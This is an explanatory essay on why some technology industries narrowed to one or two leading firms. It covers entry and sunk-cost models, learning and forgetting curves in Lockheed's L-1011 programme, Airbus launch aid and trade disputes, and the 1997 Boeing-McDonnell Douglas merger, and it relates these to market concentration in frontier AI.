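# Technology industries that narrowed to one or two firms, and what they imply for frontier AI

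## Why some industries have room for only one or two firms

A few of the world's most advanced products come from one or two companies, in industries that once had many. About two dozen companies once made chips at the leading edge, meaning the most capable that anyone could make at the time. One now leads: TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Large airliners are, roughly, passenger jets with more than 100 seats, and Benkard (2004) counted just two major producers in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*. Economists say such a market has tipped, meaning that it moved to one or two suppliers at the leading edge and the others stopped competing there.

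Few companies make frontier models, the AI models that rank among the most capable of their time. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI". *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier run already at roughly $1.5 billion in 2026. Whether frontier AI will narrow as the older industries did depends on why they narrowed, and high cost is only part of the reason.

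### Sunk costs, natural monopoly and how to measure concentration

A sunk cost is spending that a firm cannot recover if its product fails or it leaves the industry. Most of the money spent designing and testing a new airliner is sunk, because the drawings are worth little if no airline orders the plane. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. For an AI company, training a model is a sunk cost, and answering one more question with it is a marginal cost.

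High sunk costs and low marginal costs suggest a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. The formal test is subadditivity. With C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q, it requires that

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for any way of splitting the output between two firms. Goldstein and Salib illustrate it with a single factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. Say the factory costs F to build and each ball costs c. One firm then pays F + c(Q1 + Q2), while two firms pay 2F + c(Q1 + Q2). The second factory wastes exactly F.

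Any industry with a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost passes this test, however small the fixed cost, and plenty of those industries have dozens of firms. Subadditivity describes the cheapest way to supply a market, but the number of firms that will find it worthwhile to enter depends on how hard they compete after entering. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) finds a strong tendency towards natural monopoly in AI, and Goldstein and Salib deny it. The size of the training cost cannot settle this disagreement.

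Market concentration is usually measured with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in the market. A single firm scores 100² = 10,000, and two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 2,500 corresponds to four firms. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

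How concentrated a market appears depends on how it is defined, because a market with many firms can still have very few at its leading edge. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores leading-edge lithography at 10,000 on a concentration index and the use of frontier AI models at only about 1,150, the equivalent of nearly nine equal firms. The AI score covers usage across a dozen providers, while Goldstein and Salib count only the companies at the very front and find three or four.

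### The simplest model of entry

Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, works through a standard model of how many firms a market has room for. Buyers spend a fixed total S on the product, whatever its price. Each firm that enters pays a sunk cost F and then decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, a fairly mild form of rivalry because no firm sets out to undercut the others.

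With N identical firms, the price settles at N/(N − 1) times marginal cost. Profit before the sunk cost is then 1/N of each firm's revenue. Revenue is itself S/N, because the firms split the spending equally, so each firm earns

S/N²

before it counts what it paid to enter. Firms keep coming in as long as that figure covers F. Entry therefore stops at about

N = √(S/F).

Suppose buyers spend a total of S = 100 and entry costs F = 1. Ten firms survive, each selling 10 worth of goods and earning 1, which just recovers its entry cost. An eleventh would reduce each firm's earnings to 0.83, below the cost of entry. If F rises to 25 and S stays the same, only two firms survive, each selling 50 and earning 25. A third would cut each firm's earnings to 11.1, so it stays out. The price also rises, from about 11 percent above marginal cost with ten firms to double marginal cost with two.

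The square root means that a market must be four times as large to support twice as many firms, because new firms divide the sales and also push down the price. Still, in this model a growing market always makes room for more firms. If F stays at 25 and S rises from 100 to 2,500, the number of firms rises from two to ten.

The result also depends on competition being mild. If two firms sell identical products and freely undercut each other, the price falls to marginal cost and neither can recover F. Sheldon notes that such a market sustains only one firm, even if F is small. When products differ to suit different tastes, competition is weaker and the market can sustain more firms.

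### When firms choose their own sunk costs

The entry model treats F as a given, like the price of a plant of the smallest efficient size. But chipmakers and aircraft companies largely choose how much to spend on development, and they spend more to get a better product. The economist John Sutton called such costs endogenous sunk costs and showed that, because of them, a bigger market may not have more firms.

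The idea grew out of Shaked and Sutton's *Natural Oligopolies* (1983), which studied products that all buyers rank in the same order, so that everyone picks the better of two products at the same price. If the expense of improving a product goes into research, the better product costs little more per unit to make, and buyers still agree on the ranking when every product sells at its unit cost. Competition among the best products then lowers their prices until nobody wants an inferior one, even at unit cost. As a result, only a limited number of firms can charge more than unit cost. The limit depends on buyers' tastes and incomes, and once the industry reaches it, neither a larger market nor a lower fixed cost makes room for another firm.

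The limit on the number of firms has two qualifications. It disappears if better products cost so much more per unit that buyers disagree about which is the best value. Many firms can then coexist at different levels of quality, as they do in most consumer goods. Where the limit does hold, it applies only to firms that earn a margin. Shaked and Sutton point out that any number of others may sell an identical, lower-quality product at cost. Their theory therefore allows for a few leading firms alongside many that make older or plainer goods for almost no profit.

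Shaked and Sutton took each product's quality as given, but in Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), firms choose the quality and pay for it before they sell anything. Suppose that a product of quality u costs u² to develop. The most basic version (u = 1) then costs 1, as in the first case above, and a product twice as good costs 4. Buyers choose the product with the most quality per unit of price. Each firm raises its development budget until spending one more unit of money brings in only one more unit of profit.

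With two firms, that point comes when each has spent an eighth of S. If S is 100, each sinks 12.5 and earns 25. Three firms would each be driven to spend 14.8 and would earn only 11.1, so the third cannot cover its costs. Both the spending and the earnings are fixed fractions of S, which means that growth changes nothing:

| Total spending by buyers (S) | Firms if entry always costs 1 | Firms if they compete on quality | Sunk cost of each firm competing on quality |
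|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 2 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 1,250 |

The market in the bottom row is a hundred times the size of the one in the top row. In the second column, the larger market has ten times as many firms. In the third column, it still has two, and all the growth has gone into bigger development budgets and higher profits for those two firms.

The number of firms that survive depends on how fast development costs rise with quality. If doubling the quality multiplied the development cost by about a thousand (u¹⁰ in place of u²), firms would stop raising quality sooner and six would survive. Market growth can also reduce the number of firms. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, ran Sutton's model with an entry cost of 101 and found that firms start competing on quality once the market reaches a size of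 about 1,000. The market then has room for a little over three firms, and that number slowly falls as the market grows. Prices rise, but quality rises faster, so buyers get more for their money even as the number of firms falls.

The theory sets a minimum level of concentration. Where quality competition is strong, the market cannot break up into many small firms, however large it grows. The theory does not predict monopoly, and it gives little indication of how far above the minimum an industry will end up. It is compatible with two firms holding equal shares and with two firms holding 90 and 10 percent.

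The floor can also be low in industries that spend heavily on research. Sutton's second book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), covers industries where several lines of research run side by side. In Sheldon's account, heavy spending pushes out rivals only if success in one line takes customers away from the others. If the resulting products are poor substitutes for each other, many firms can each spend heavily in their own niche. Sheldon's own subject, US biotechnology, is an intermediate case. Companies spent 71 percent of their sales on research in the late 1990s, and from 1998 six firms, rather than one or two, accounted for over 80 percent of American trials of genetically modified crops.

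The evidence for a floor on concentration is decent, though much of it comes from industries very different from technology industries such as lithography. Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where the escalating cost was mostly advertising. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets with and without endogenous sunk costs, which are sunk costs that firms choose, and found support for most of the predictions. Minimum concentration was higher in markets with endogenous sunk costs, and market growth reduced it less. The floor explains why a market has few firms, but not why it has one, two or three.

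### Learning from production

Everything so far assumes that rivals have the same marginal cost. In some industries the firm that has produced more also produces more cheaply. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence in 1936 and found a regular decline. In its usual form, his learning curve is

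cost = A · E^(−b),

where A is the cost of the first unit, E is the number of units the firm has made so far and b sets the speed of the fall. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost drops each time E doubles. A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to a b of about 0.32. If the first airplane costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51.2. Each further saving takes twice as much production as the last.

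Wartime production of the B-17 bomber shows how large the effect can be. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* studies Boeing's B-17 factory in Seattle. The first five planes of the production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944, a plane took 15,316 hours. A learning curve fitted to the data shows labour per plane falling by 27.9 percent with each doubling of cumulative output.

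Mishina is wary of reading too much into that number. Monthly output rose along with cumulative output for most of the period, so the statistics alone can hardly separate the effect of experience from the effect of scale. Wright attributed the decline to more practised workers, fewer interruptions and better tooling. These reasons closely match the benefits of dividing up work that Adam Smith described in a pin factory in 1776, and those benefits depend on the scale of production. The distinction between experience and scale matters because a newcomer can buy a big factory but cannot buy experience in the same way.

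If the savings do come from experience, a late entrant is at a serious cost disadvantage. Suppose the leader has built 80 planes and the entrant 10, with a learning rate of 20 percent. The entrant is three doublings behind, and its planes cost almost twice as much to build. It may have to sell below cost for years to catch up. Theorists have therefore argued, as Benkard notes, that steep learning curves tend to concentrate an industry over time. The argument assumes that the experience stays inside the firm. If rivals can hire the engineers or copy the methods, the lead is worth much less.

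### Four causes to test

The models suggest two candidate causes. The first is the capital threshold, the least a firm must spend on one product generation to stay at the leading edge. It corresponds to F, except that the firm must pay it again for every generation. The second is learning, which gives the leader a lower marginal cost than its rivals. Two more causes, which the models leave out, affect whether a newcomer can enter. One is switching costs, the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. An airline that has trained its pilots and stocked spare parts for one maker's jets will not readily buy another's, so an entrant competes for only part of S. An explanation based on the capital threshold alone would also have to explain why memory chips and cloud computing, which require enormous investment, have each kept three leaders.

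State support, the fourth cause, can reduce or increase the number of firms, because a government may protect a leader or pay for a challenger. In the earlier example with S = 100 and F = 25, the market has room for two firms, and a third would stay out because it would earn only 11.1. If its government covers 14 of the 25, the third firm pays 11 and ends up slightly ahead. The two incumbents now earn 11.1 each instead of 25. They will keep selling the current product because they have already spent the money on it, but they have much less reason to pay another 25 for the next one.

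## Airliners, 1952 to 1984: learning curves and Lockheed's exit

Britain's de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952. Within a decade Boeing, Douglas and Convair in the United States, Sud Aviation in France and several other British firms were selling or developing jets. Lockheed joined late with the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body (a jet with two aisles). It built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, then stopped making airliners. Lockheed later gave an economist its records of the labour used on each plane, so outsiders can examine this failure more closely than almost any other in the industry.

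Few companies could afford the failure of a new model. Benkard puts development costs, in 1994 dollars, at $3.6 billion for the Boeing 747, the first wide-body, and $2.5 billion for the Lockheed L-1011. The 747 nearly bankrupted Boeing. To recover its development costs, Lockheed had to earn about $10 million above production cost on each of its 250 planes, which sold for roughly $60 million apiece.

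Airliners also sell in very small numbers. By the late 1990s the most popular jet, the Boeing 737, had sold fewer than 3,000 in 32 years, and the 747 was the only wide-body to have passed 1,000. A factory that makes a million of something does nearly all its work on the flat part of the learning curve, but Lockheed's whole production run was only 250 planes. Suppose the first plane costs 100 and the learning rate is 20 percent. A run of 500 planes then costs about 20 per plane on average, and a run of 250 costs about 25. If two makers split a market of 500 planes equally, each therefore has an average cost per plane about a quarter higher than a single maker would.

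### The L-1011 against the DC-10

Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each designed a three-engine wide-body for airlines that wanted a plane smaller than the 747. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 entered service in 1971 and Lockheed's L-1011 in 1972. Benkard cites the writer John Newhouse, who described the two planes as essentially perfect substitutes and the price competition between them as very fierce. In the theory of entry, this is the worst case, because neither firm recovers its sunk cost.

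Lockheed also had bad luck. Rolls-Royce, the only supplier of the L-1011's engine, went bankrupt in 1971, and Congress had to guarantee $250 million of loans to keep Lockheed going. Without that guarantee, the contest might have ended then, with much smaller losses. Air travel was volatile throughout the 1970s, and Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. To win orders, Lockheed offered four basic versions of the L-1011, so it built an average of just over 60 planes per version.

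McDonnell Douglas outlasted Lockheed and sold its last DC-10 in 1989. It never regained its strength in airliners, and Boeing bought it in 1997.

### Learning and forgetting on the production line

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) analyses the direct labour hours for each L-1011, with complete figures for 238 of the 250 planes. The figures cover Lockheed's own plants in California and leave out the wings and other large parts that subcontractors made. Plane 112, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181 in March 1980.

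The traditional learning curve cannot produce a rise in hours per plane, because cumulative output never falls. Benkard tried several other explanations. The speed of the production line explained little. Lockheed's machinists went on strike at the end of 1977, but the company was building very few planes then, and hours per plane peaked more than two years later. That peak came when output had recovered, whereas it would have come when output was lowest if Lockheed had been paying idle workers through the slump.

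A model in which experience wears out did fit. Economists call this organizational forgetting, the loss of a firm's production experience over time. In the model

E(t) = δ · E(t − 1) + q(t − 1),

where E is the firm's stock of experience, q is the number of planes it builds in a month and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The traditional curve is the special case δ = 1. The model also allows for incomplete spillover between versions of the plane. In 1978 Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, and experience with the older versions might not have carried over fully to it.

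| Model | Learning rate | Experience kept after a month | Experience kept after a year | Spillover between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, planes 1 to 112 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traditional, all 238 planes | 18% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With forgetting | 36% | 95.2% | 55% | 100% |
| With forgetting and incomplete spillover | 36% | 96.0% | 61% | 70% |

The traditional curve fitted to all the planes leaves roughly 40 percent of the variation in hours unexplained, while the model in the bottom row leaves about 7 percent. The model's learning rate of 36 percent is the fall in hours when the *surviving* stock of experience doubles. A firm may never double that stock, so the rate is not directly comparable with the traditional figures.

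Losing 39 percent of all experience in a year is a high rate, but earlier studies of wartime shipyards and service franchises had implied even faster losses, with only 5 to 15 percent surviving a year. An airliner takes 7 to 15 months to build, and a worker may spend up to four weeks on a single assembly, so workers repeat many tasks only rarely. Lockheed lost more experience when it laid workers off in the slumps, because it often could not get the same people back. Its union contract also gave senior workers "bumping rights", which let them move up into a vacant job or take a junior colleague's job when jobs were cut. A single vacancy could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

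Because experience with one type carried over only partly to the other, building both took more labour. The first L-1011-500 needed about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the older type would have. If Lockheed had built both types in equal numbers, each plane would have continued to take about 11 percent more hours than if it had built only one type. Experience probably carries over even less between different aircraft programmes. This would weaken the argument, often used by European governments to defend their subsidies to Airbus, that military contracts indirectly help American makers of airliners, because that argument depends partly on experience with military planes making civilian ones cheaper.

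When a firm forgets some of what it has learned, its costs depend mostly on how fast it is producing now. If output stays at q planes a month, the stock of experience settles at q/(1 − δ), where δ is the share of experience kept each month. That is 25q when δ is 0.96. A maker of 20 planes a year settles at a stock of about 42, and a maker of 40 a year at about 83, no matter how many planes either built in the past. The faster producer needs about a third fewer hours per plane.

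Benkard used the model to estimate how many hours other production plans would have taken. The actual plan took an average of 381,500 hours per plane. Building a steady 20 planes a year would have taken slightly more, 385,100, because it would have lost the efficiency of the busy years. Building only one version at that pace would have lowered the average to 373,700. Building one version at 40 a year would have lowered it to 324,600, 15 percent less than the actual plan.

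These estimates come from a single aircraft, and the data cannot separate forgetting by individual workers from losses through turnover. Forgetting is hard to detect in military production because output is smoother. Benkard points out that the same military data could fit a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting or a 25 percent rate with some. When he wrote, researchers had found forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which rely heavily on labour and have high turnover. In chipmaking, learning comes mainly from engineers who keep adjusting the process. A company can write down a better process setting, so this knowledge may survive layoffs better than a riveter's skill.

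### When learning leads to dominance

A firm on a learning curve earns the price of each plane it sells and also lowers its costs on later planes. If a plane costs 100 to build and the experience will save 30 on later planes, its true cost is 70. Selling it at 80 is therefore worthwhile, even though the accounts show a loss of 20.

Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, built an early model of an industry where firms learn in this way. He found that a monopolist that does not discount the future and knows what demand and costs will be should act in every period as if its marginal cost were already at the final level. If that cost will fall from 100 to 30, the firm should price even the first unit as though it cost 30. *学習効果と動態的市場競争*, a Japanese paper on learning and competition by 李, restates this result.

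Having a rival gives a firm another reason to produce early. Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance*, studied a two-period market in which each firm considers how its own learning will affect the other. A firm that produces a lot today will have lower costs tomorrow, so its rival plans to produce less. Firms may therefore produce heavily at first and cut back later, even though their costs are falling. If a little of each firm's learning reaches the other, firms that ignore their effect on the rival produce more, but firms that consider it produce less, because part of what they spend on gaining experience helps the rival.

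Neither incentive by itself means that one firm will win. The argument for dominance relies on feedback, in which the firm with lower costs sells more, learns more and so lowers its costs further. Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies* (1988) identifies conditions under which this process ends in monopoly and others under which competition survives. A 1985 draft of the paper gives an example in which entry requires only a small sunk cost, yet the threat of entry has no effect on the incumbent, because a newcomer that expects to lose the price war will not pay even that.

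*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms with somewhat different products that compete on price for one buyer after another. It defines dominance as "increasing" if the firm that is ahead is more likely to win the next sale, and as stronger still if that probability rises with the length of the lead. Cabral and Riordan proved that both hold under some conditions, but they also constructed cases where both fail, even when a firm reaches the bottom of its learning curve after only two sales. A follower one sale away from the bottom has a lot to gain from that sale, so it may be willing to cut its price further than a leader that has nothing more to learn.

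Cabral and Riordan also found that when a longer lead improves a firm's chance of winning, the firms would be better off without the learning curve, because they compete so hard for early sales that buyers get more than the whole benefit of it. When firms have fixed costs they can avoid by leaving the market, a firm can also use a low price to drive its rival out.

None of these models includes forgetting, but the L-1011 estimates allow a simple calculation of its effect. Suppose the leader has a stock of experience of 80 and the follower has 10, so the follower needs 3.7 times as many hours per plane. If both build 20 planes a year from then on, after three years the follower needs only about 27 percent more hours per plane than the leader, compared with about 55 percent more without forgetting. An old lead is therefore worth less when firms forget, and a newcomer that can win half the orders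 catches up quickly.

Winning half the orders is difficult. If the leader's lower costs let it sell 30 planes a year against the follower's 10, their stocks of experience settle at about 63 and 21 planes, and the follower needs twice as many hours per plane for as long as those shares last. On a traditional learning curve, both firms' costs would keep falling and the gap in hours would slowly close. Forgetting prevents this. It also raises a firm's costs after it loses a few orders, just when it needs to cut its price. Lockheed was in this position after the slump of the mid-1970s.

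### Fourteen years of selling below cost

For nearly the whole production run, Lockheed sold the L-1011 for less than its average variable cost (the labour, materials and other inputs that went into each plane). Benkard estimates the total loss at about $2.5 billion, on top of a similar amount Lockheed had already spent on development. The first ten planes cost around $220 million each to build, in 1994 dollars, while the yearly average price stayed between roughly $55 million and $67 million.

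Faster production alone would not have ended Lockheed's losses. In the cost formula that Benkard used, each hour of labour adds $120 to the cost of a plane. At that rate, the 15 percent saving from building a single version at 40 a year would have been worth nearly $7 million per plane, but Lockheed was losing about $10 million per plane before development costs. It also needed to charge more, but it could not raise the price much while the DC-10 was on sale.

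Standard theory can explain losses in the first few years of a programme, but fourteen years of losses are harder to explain, and some economists concluded that a rational firm would have raised its price or quit. To test this, Benkard built a model of the wide-body market. Each year, every maker decides whether to carry on or close its line for a scrap value of around $500 million and, if it carries on, how many planes to build. An outsider can pay to enter. Demand and each plane's appeal to airlines vary at random. Every firm maximizes the expected value of its future profits, knowing that its rivals do the same.

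He estimated costs and demand separately, without using data on profit margins, so predicting those margins was a real test of the model, and it did fairly well. It predicted prices below cost in most years of the L-1011's life and an exit in 1985, a year after production actually ended. For 1972 it predicted a price equal to 49 percent of cost, and the actual figure was 48 percent. That match is weaker than it looks, because the model's price was $99 million and the real one was about $63 million, so its cost must have been too high by about the same proportion. It also predicted prices well above the real ones from 1973 to 1975, perhaps because it underestimated how similar the L-1011 and the DC-10 were.

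In the model, Lockheed's persistence makes sense because it could not recover the money it had spent on development. Each year it weighed the value of closing against the chance of better years ahead, and until the end that chance seemed good enough. Each sale also brought experience that would be valuable if those years came. In one simulated history, a small wide-body has a run much like Lockheed's. It enters in the fourth year, loses money every year and leaves in the eighth after losing about $6 billion, although every decision was the best available at the time. Across a long simulation, about 60 percent of planes end up profitable, usually after 10 to 15 years.

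Lockheed's losses are therefore compatible with rational behaviour, but its managers may not have reasoned this way. A company that was reluctant to admit defeat might have stayed just as long. The prices also do not prove that either maker was trying to drive the other out. *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997) showed that predation can be rational when firms learn, but that a price below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of it.

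Lockheed had little control over its price because, according to the demand estimates, a plane whose price rose by 1 percent lost 4 to 10 percent of its sales, mostly to other wide-bodies. Benkard left switching costs out of the model because he believed they were small. He points out that 10 to 20 percent of the wide-body fleet changed operators each year, and that one L-1011 did so 22 times. This is good evidence that airlines can trade planes cheaply, but weaker evidence that an airline can cheaply switch types, since that L-1011 moved among only six airlines, and the later ones may already have had crews who could fly it.

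Benkard's model gives only limited support to the idea that learning leads to monopoly. Over a long simulation, an average of 3.8 types of wide-body are on the market, and the best-selling type takes about 40 percent of sales. Benkard had to limit the model to four types to make it solvable, so the average might otherwise be higher. Small wide-bodies cost an average of $50.6 million each to build, not far above the lowest possible $47.3 million, so most production comes from firms that have already done most of their learning. A newcomer's years of losses before it reaches that point in effect add to its development cost.

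### Would a cap on market share have helped?

If learning lowers costs, splitting production among more firms wastes some of the benefit. But a dominant firm can charge more. Benkard tested which effect is larger by solving the model again with each firm limited to 60 percent of the planes sold in a year, and then to 51 percent. For each limit, he simulated 10,000 histories, starting from the industry as it was in 1994.

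| | Cap at 60% | Cap at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss to buyers and makers together | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Simulations in which the cap did harm | 94% | 93% |

The cap takes effect mostly when one plane is both better and cheaper to build than the others. It forces the maker of that plane to produce less, which hurts airlines immediately and slows the leader's learning. The weaker makers sell more and move down their own learning curves, but on average this does not make up for the loss. Airlines bear almost all the loss, while makers as a group are barely affected. In a few histories the cap does a lot of good, because the firms it protected later overtake the early leader. The largest gain was about 12 percent and the largest loss about 14 percent, and no regulator could know in advance whether to expect a gain or a loss.

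In the same model, a monopolist that fears no entry sells well under half as many planes as competing firms do, and airlines are much worse off, so the case against a cap does not support monopoly. A planner maximizing total benefit would sell about 40 percent more planes than the competing firms, with an average of only 2.4 models on the market, but would raise total benefit by only about 10 percent. The small number of models is consistent with the suggestion in *Learning and Forgetting* that rivalry might produce too many versions of each plane. *Is Dynamic Competition Socially Beneficial?*, a more general study of pricing to gain experience, also finds that the loss from leaving such markets to competition appears small.

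These results should be applied to real companies with some care, because the model could handle only firms that make one plane each. A 60 percent cap in the model therefore restricts a single successful aircraft. Boeing sells several aircraft and can set their prices together, which lets it keep prices higher than separate makers would. The model also assumes that a cap doesn't affect how much firms invest in better planes. Benkard expects that a cap would reduce that investment and make the harm larger.

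## Airliners, 1970 to 2026: Airbus, the 1997 merger and attempts at entry

Airbus put its first wide-body, the A300, into service in 1974, two years after Lockheed's L-1011, and at first it sold even worse than the L-1011. Airbus won almost no orders in 1976. In 1977 it lent four planes to the American carrier Eastern Air Lines for six months free, and in 1978 Eastern bought 23. Airbus could wait for customers because European governments were paying for most of its development. It now delivers more airliners than any other company.

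When Airbus began operations in December 1970, Boeing had 60 percent of the world market and Douglas another 26 percent, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. Several European airliners had failed commercially in the 1960s, and France, West Germany and Britain wanted a joint competitor. In the resulting consortium, national aircraft companies each developed and built parts of the plane, while Airbus handled sales and service.

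### How launch aid changed the risk

The member companies received launch aid, which is a government loan for developing an aircraft. The maker repays it through a royalty on each delivery, so if the plane sells badly, the government bears part of the loss.

Suppose a plane costs $10 billion to develop and brings in $20 million per sale above the cost of building it. The government sets the royalty so that 750 sales will repay its loan (ignoring interest). The maker then ends up with the following profit or loss:

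| Share of development cost covered by launch aid | If 750 planes sell | If 250 planes sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion profit | $5 billion loss |
| 33% | $5 billion profit | $2.8 billion loss |
| 75% | $5 billion profit | No profit or loss |

In this example, the aid reduces or removes the loss on a failed plane but adds nothing to the profit on a successful one. The bottom row is close to Airbus's early position. *International Trade* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites an estimate that launch aid had covered about 75 percent of Airbus's development costs. The aid also affected rivals. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas could each hope that the other would run out of money first, but neither could expect several European governments to do so.

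Seabright (2005), in *National and European Champions*, argues that airliners suit this kind of support unusually well because airlines' needs are fairly simple to describe. They want planes that carry a given number of passengers a given distance, safely and at the lowest fuel cost. A newcomer needs commitment more than flexibility, so open-ended funding can help. Seabright doubts that such support would work in many other industries, because governments are slow to close projects that fail. Even in aerospace, state money could not rescue a plane that airlines did not want. Britain and France also paid for the supersonic Concorde, but only 14 went into service.

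### Limits on the aid, and the WTO cases

When Airbus began to win American orders in the late 1970s, the US government considered a duty to offset Airbus's subsidies. American airlines objected because they were benefiting from Airbus's aggressive selling. The 1979 Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft removed tariffs and quotas but, as GAO notes, lacked clear rules on subsidies.

In 1992 the United States and the European Community set firmer limits on government support in the *Application of the GATT Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft*. The agreement banned new support for production and limited launch aid to 33 percent of a new plane's development cost. The maker had to pay at least the government's borrowing rate on most of the loan and one percentage point more on the rest. It had to repay everything within 17 years if the plane sold as forecast. It could still repay most of the money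 late, since only 20 percent was due by the time it had delivered 40 percent of the forecast number of planes. The agreement also capped the benefit from government research at 3 percent of the civil aircraft industry's annual turnover, or 4 percent of any one firm's.

The 1992 agreement's limit on research support was aimed at the United States. In a study for the European side, the law firm Arnold & Porter estimated that military and space programmes and tax breaks had given American makers $18 billion to $22 billion of indirect support between 1976 and 1990. A study for the US government put net support to Airbus at $13.1 billion. The US International Trade Commission found the launch aid figures broadly accurate but thought that nobody could measure indirect support until the two sides agreed on what it was, which they never did. FlightGlobal blames the agreement's failure on this vague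 definition and the lack of means to enforce it.

In October 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and challenged Airbus's subsidies at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU filed a counterclaim over Boeing's, according to the US Commerce Department's Enforcement and Compliance office. The WTO's appeal judges ruled for both sides, finding in 2011 that launch aid had caused Boeing to lose sales and in 2012 that research contracts and tax breaks for Boeing had harmed Airbus. WTO arbitrators then allowed the United States to impose penalties on $7.5 billion of European trade a year, and the EU to impose them on about $4 billion of American trade. In June 2021 the two sides suspended their tariffs for five years. They also agreed to share information on other countries' subsidies to aircraft makers, which AirInsight takes to mean China's. By then Airbus was already larger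 than Boeing, so the penalties came too late to affect how many firms survived.

### Did launch aid add a competitor?

American officials saw launch aid as a subsidy that took sales from unsubsidized companies. Its defenders see it as the reason airlines can still choose between two makers. Both views can be right, and economists have tried to measure how much each side gained or lost.

Seabright and Damien Neven simulated the industry in 1995 and estimated that governments would earn a comfortable return on their investment in Airbus. Most of the gain came at the expense of Boeing's profits. Airlines gained only modestly, because competition lowered prices but also split production among more planes and weakened McDonnell Douglas. Seabright concludes that such a subsidy may benefit Europe and still be a waste for the world as a whole.

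Irwin and Pavcnik (2004), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, estimated that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7 percent after the 1992 agreement limited subsidies, which is consistent with a 5 percent rise in the makers' marginal costs. The price rise suggests that airlines had been receiving a good part of the subsidy through lower prices, although the aircraft market also changed in other ways in the early 1990s.

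They also simulated the entry of Airbus's largest plane, the A380, and found that it could take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range wide-body market from Boeing's 747, but would take even more from Airbus's own planes. Airbus delivered 251 A380s, one more than Lockheed's total for the L-1011. But Airbus had launch aid for the A380, and its other planes were selling well, so it could stop making the A380 and stay in business.

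Nobody knows whether McDonnell Douglas would have survived without Airbus. If it would have, launch aid replaced a weak American second firm with a strong European one; otherwise, launch aid prevented a monopoly. Seabright thinks the US government would probably not have let Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas if Airbus had not existed, so McDonnell Douglas's survival seems more likely to me than its decline may suggest.

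### The 1997 merger

Boeing agreed to buy McDonnell Douglas in December 1996. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* sets out what the purchase added to Boeing's position:

| | Boeing alone | Boeing with McDonnell Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| All large airliners on order, by value | 64% | 70% |
| Narrow-bodies (one aisle) on order | 55% | 66% |
| Wide-bodies on order | 71% | 73% |
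| Airliners in service | 60% | 84% |

Airbus had the remaining 30 percent of orders. On those shares, the merger raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index from about 5,030 to 5,800, in a market already far above the American threshold for high concentration.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nevertheless cleared the deal by four votes to one. The majority accepted that McDonnell Douglas was not about to fail, but concluded that it no longer had any real influence on competition. For decades the company had invested much less than its rivals in new planes and factories. Its models did not share cockpits or engines, so an airline that bought several of them saved little on pilot training and spare parts. Almost all of the forty airlines that FTC staff interviewed agreed that the company's commercial division no longer mattered, and the majority saw no plausible strategy that could revive it.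 The majority also denied that it was protecting a national champion.

Commissioner Mary Azcuenaga of the Federal Trade Commission dissented. McDonnell Douglas had won 4 percent of orders in 1996 and still had $7 billion of planes to deliver, and she believed its bids still restrained its rivals' prices. Evidence from Brussels partly supports her. Twenty airlines told the European Commission that McDonnell Douglas had competed for orders they gave to Boeing or Airbus, and 13 of them said this had improved their terms. A study of 52 sales contests between 1994 and 1996, prepared for Airbus, found that Airbus's prices were over 7 percent lower, relative to list price, when McDonnell Douglas took part.

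Airlines therefore still benefited from having a third bidder until shortly before the merger. But McDonnell Douglas cancelled its planned new wide-body in October 1996, and then received almost no firm orders. An airline keeps a plane for decades and needs parts and support throughout, so it avoids a maker it expects to leave the market. Once enough airlines expect this, the maker has to leave. By 1997 the European Commission could find no buyer for the business except Boeing, so forcing a sale to another company would not have preserved a third competitor.

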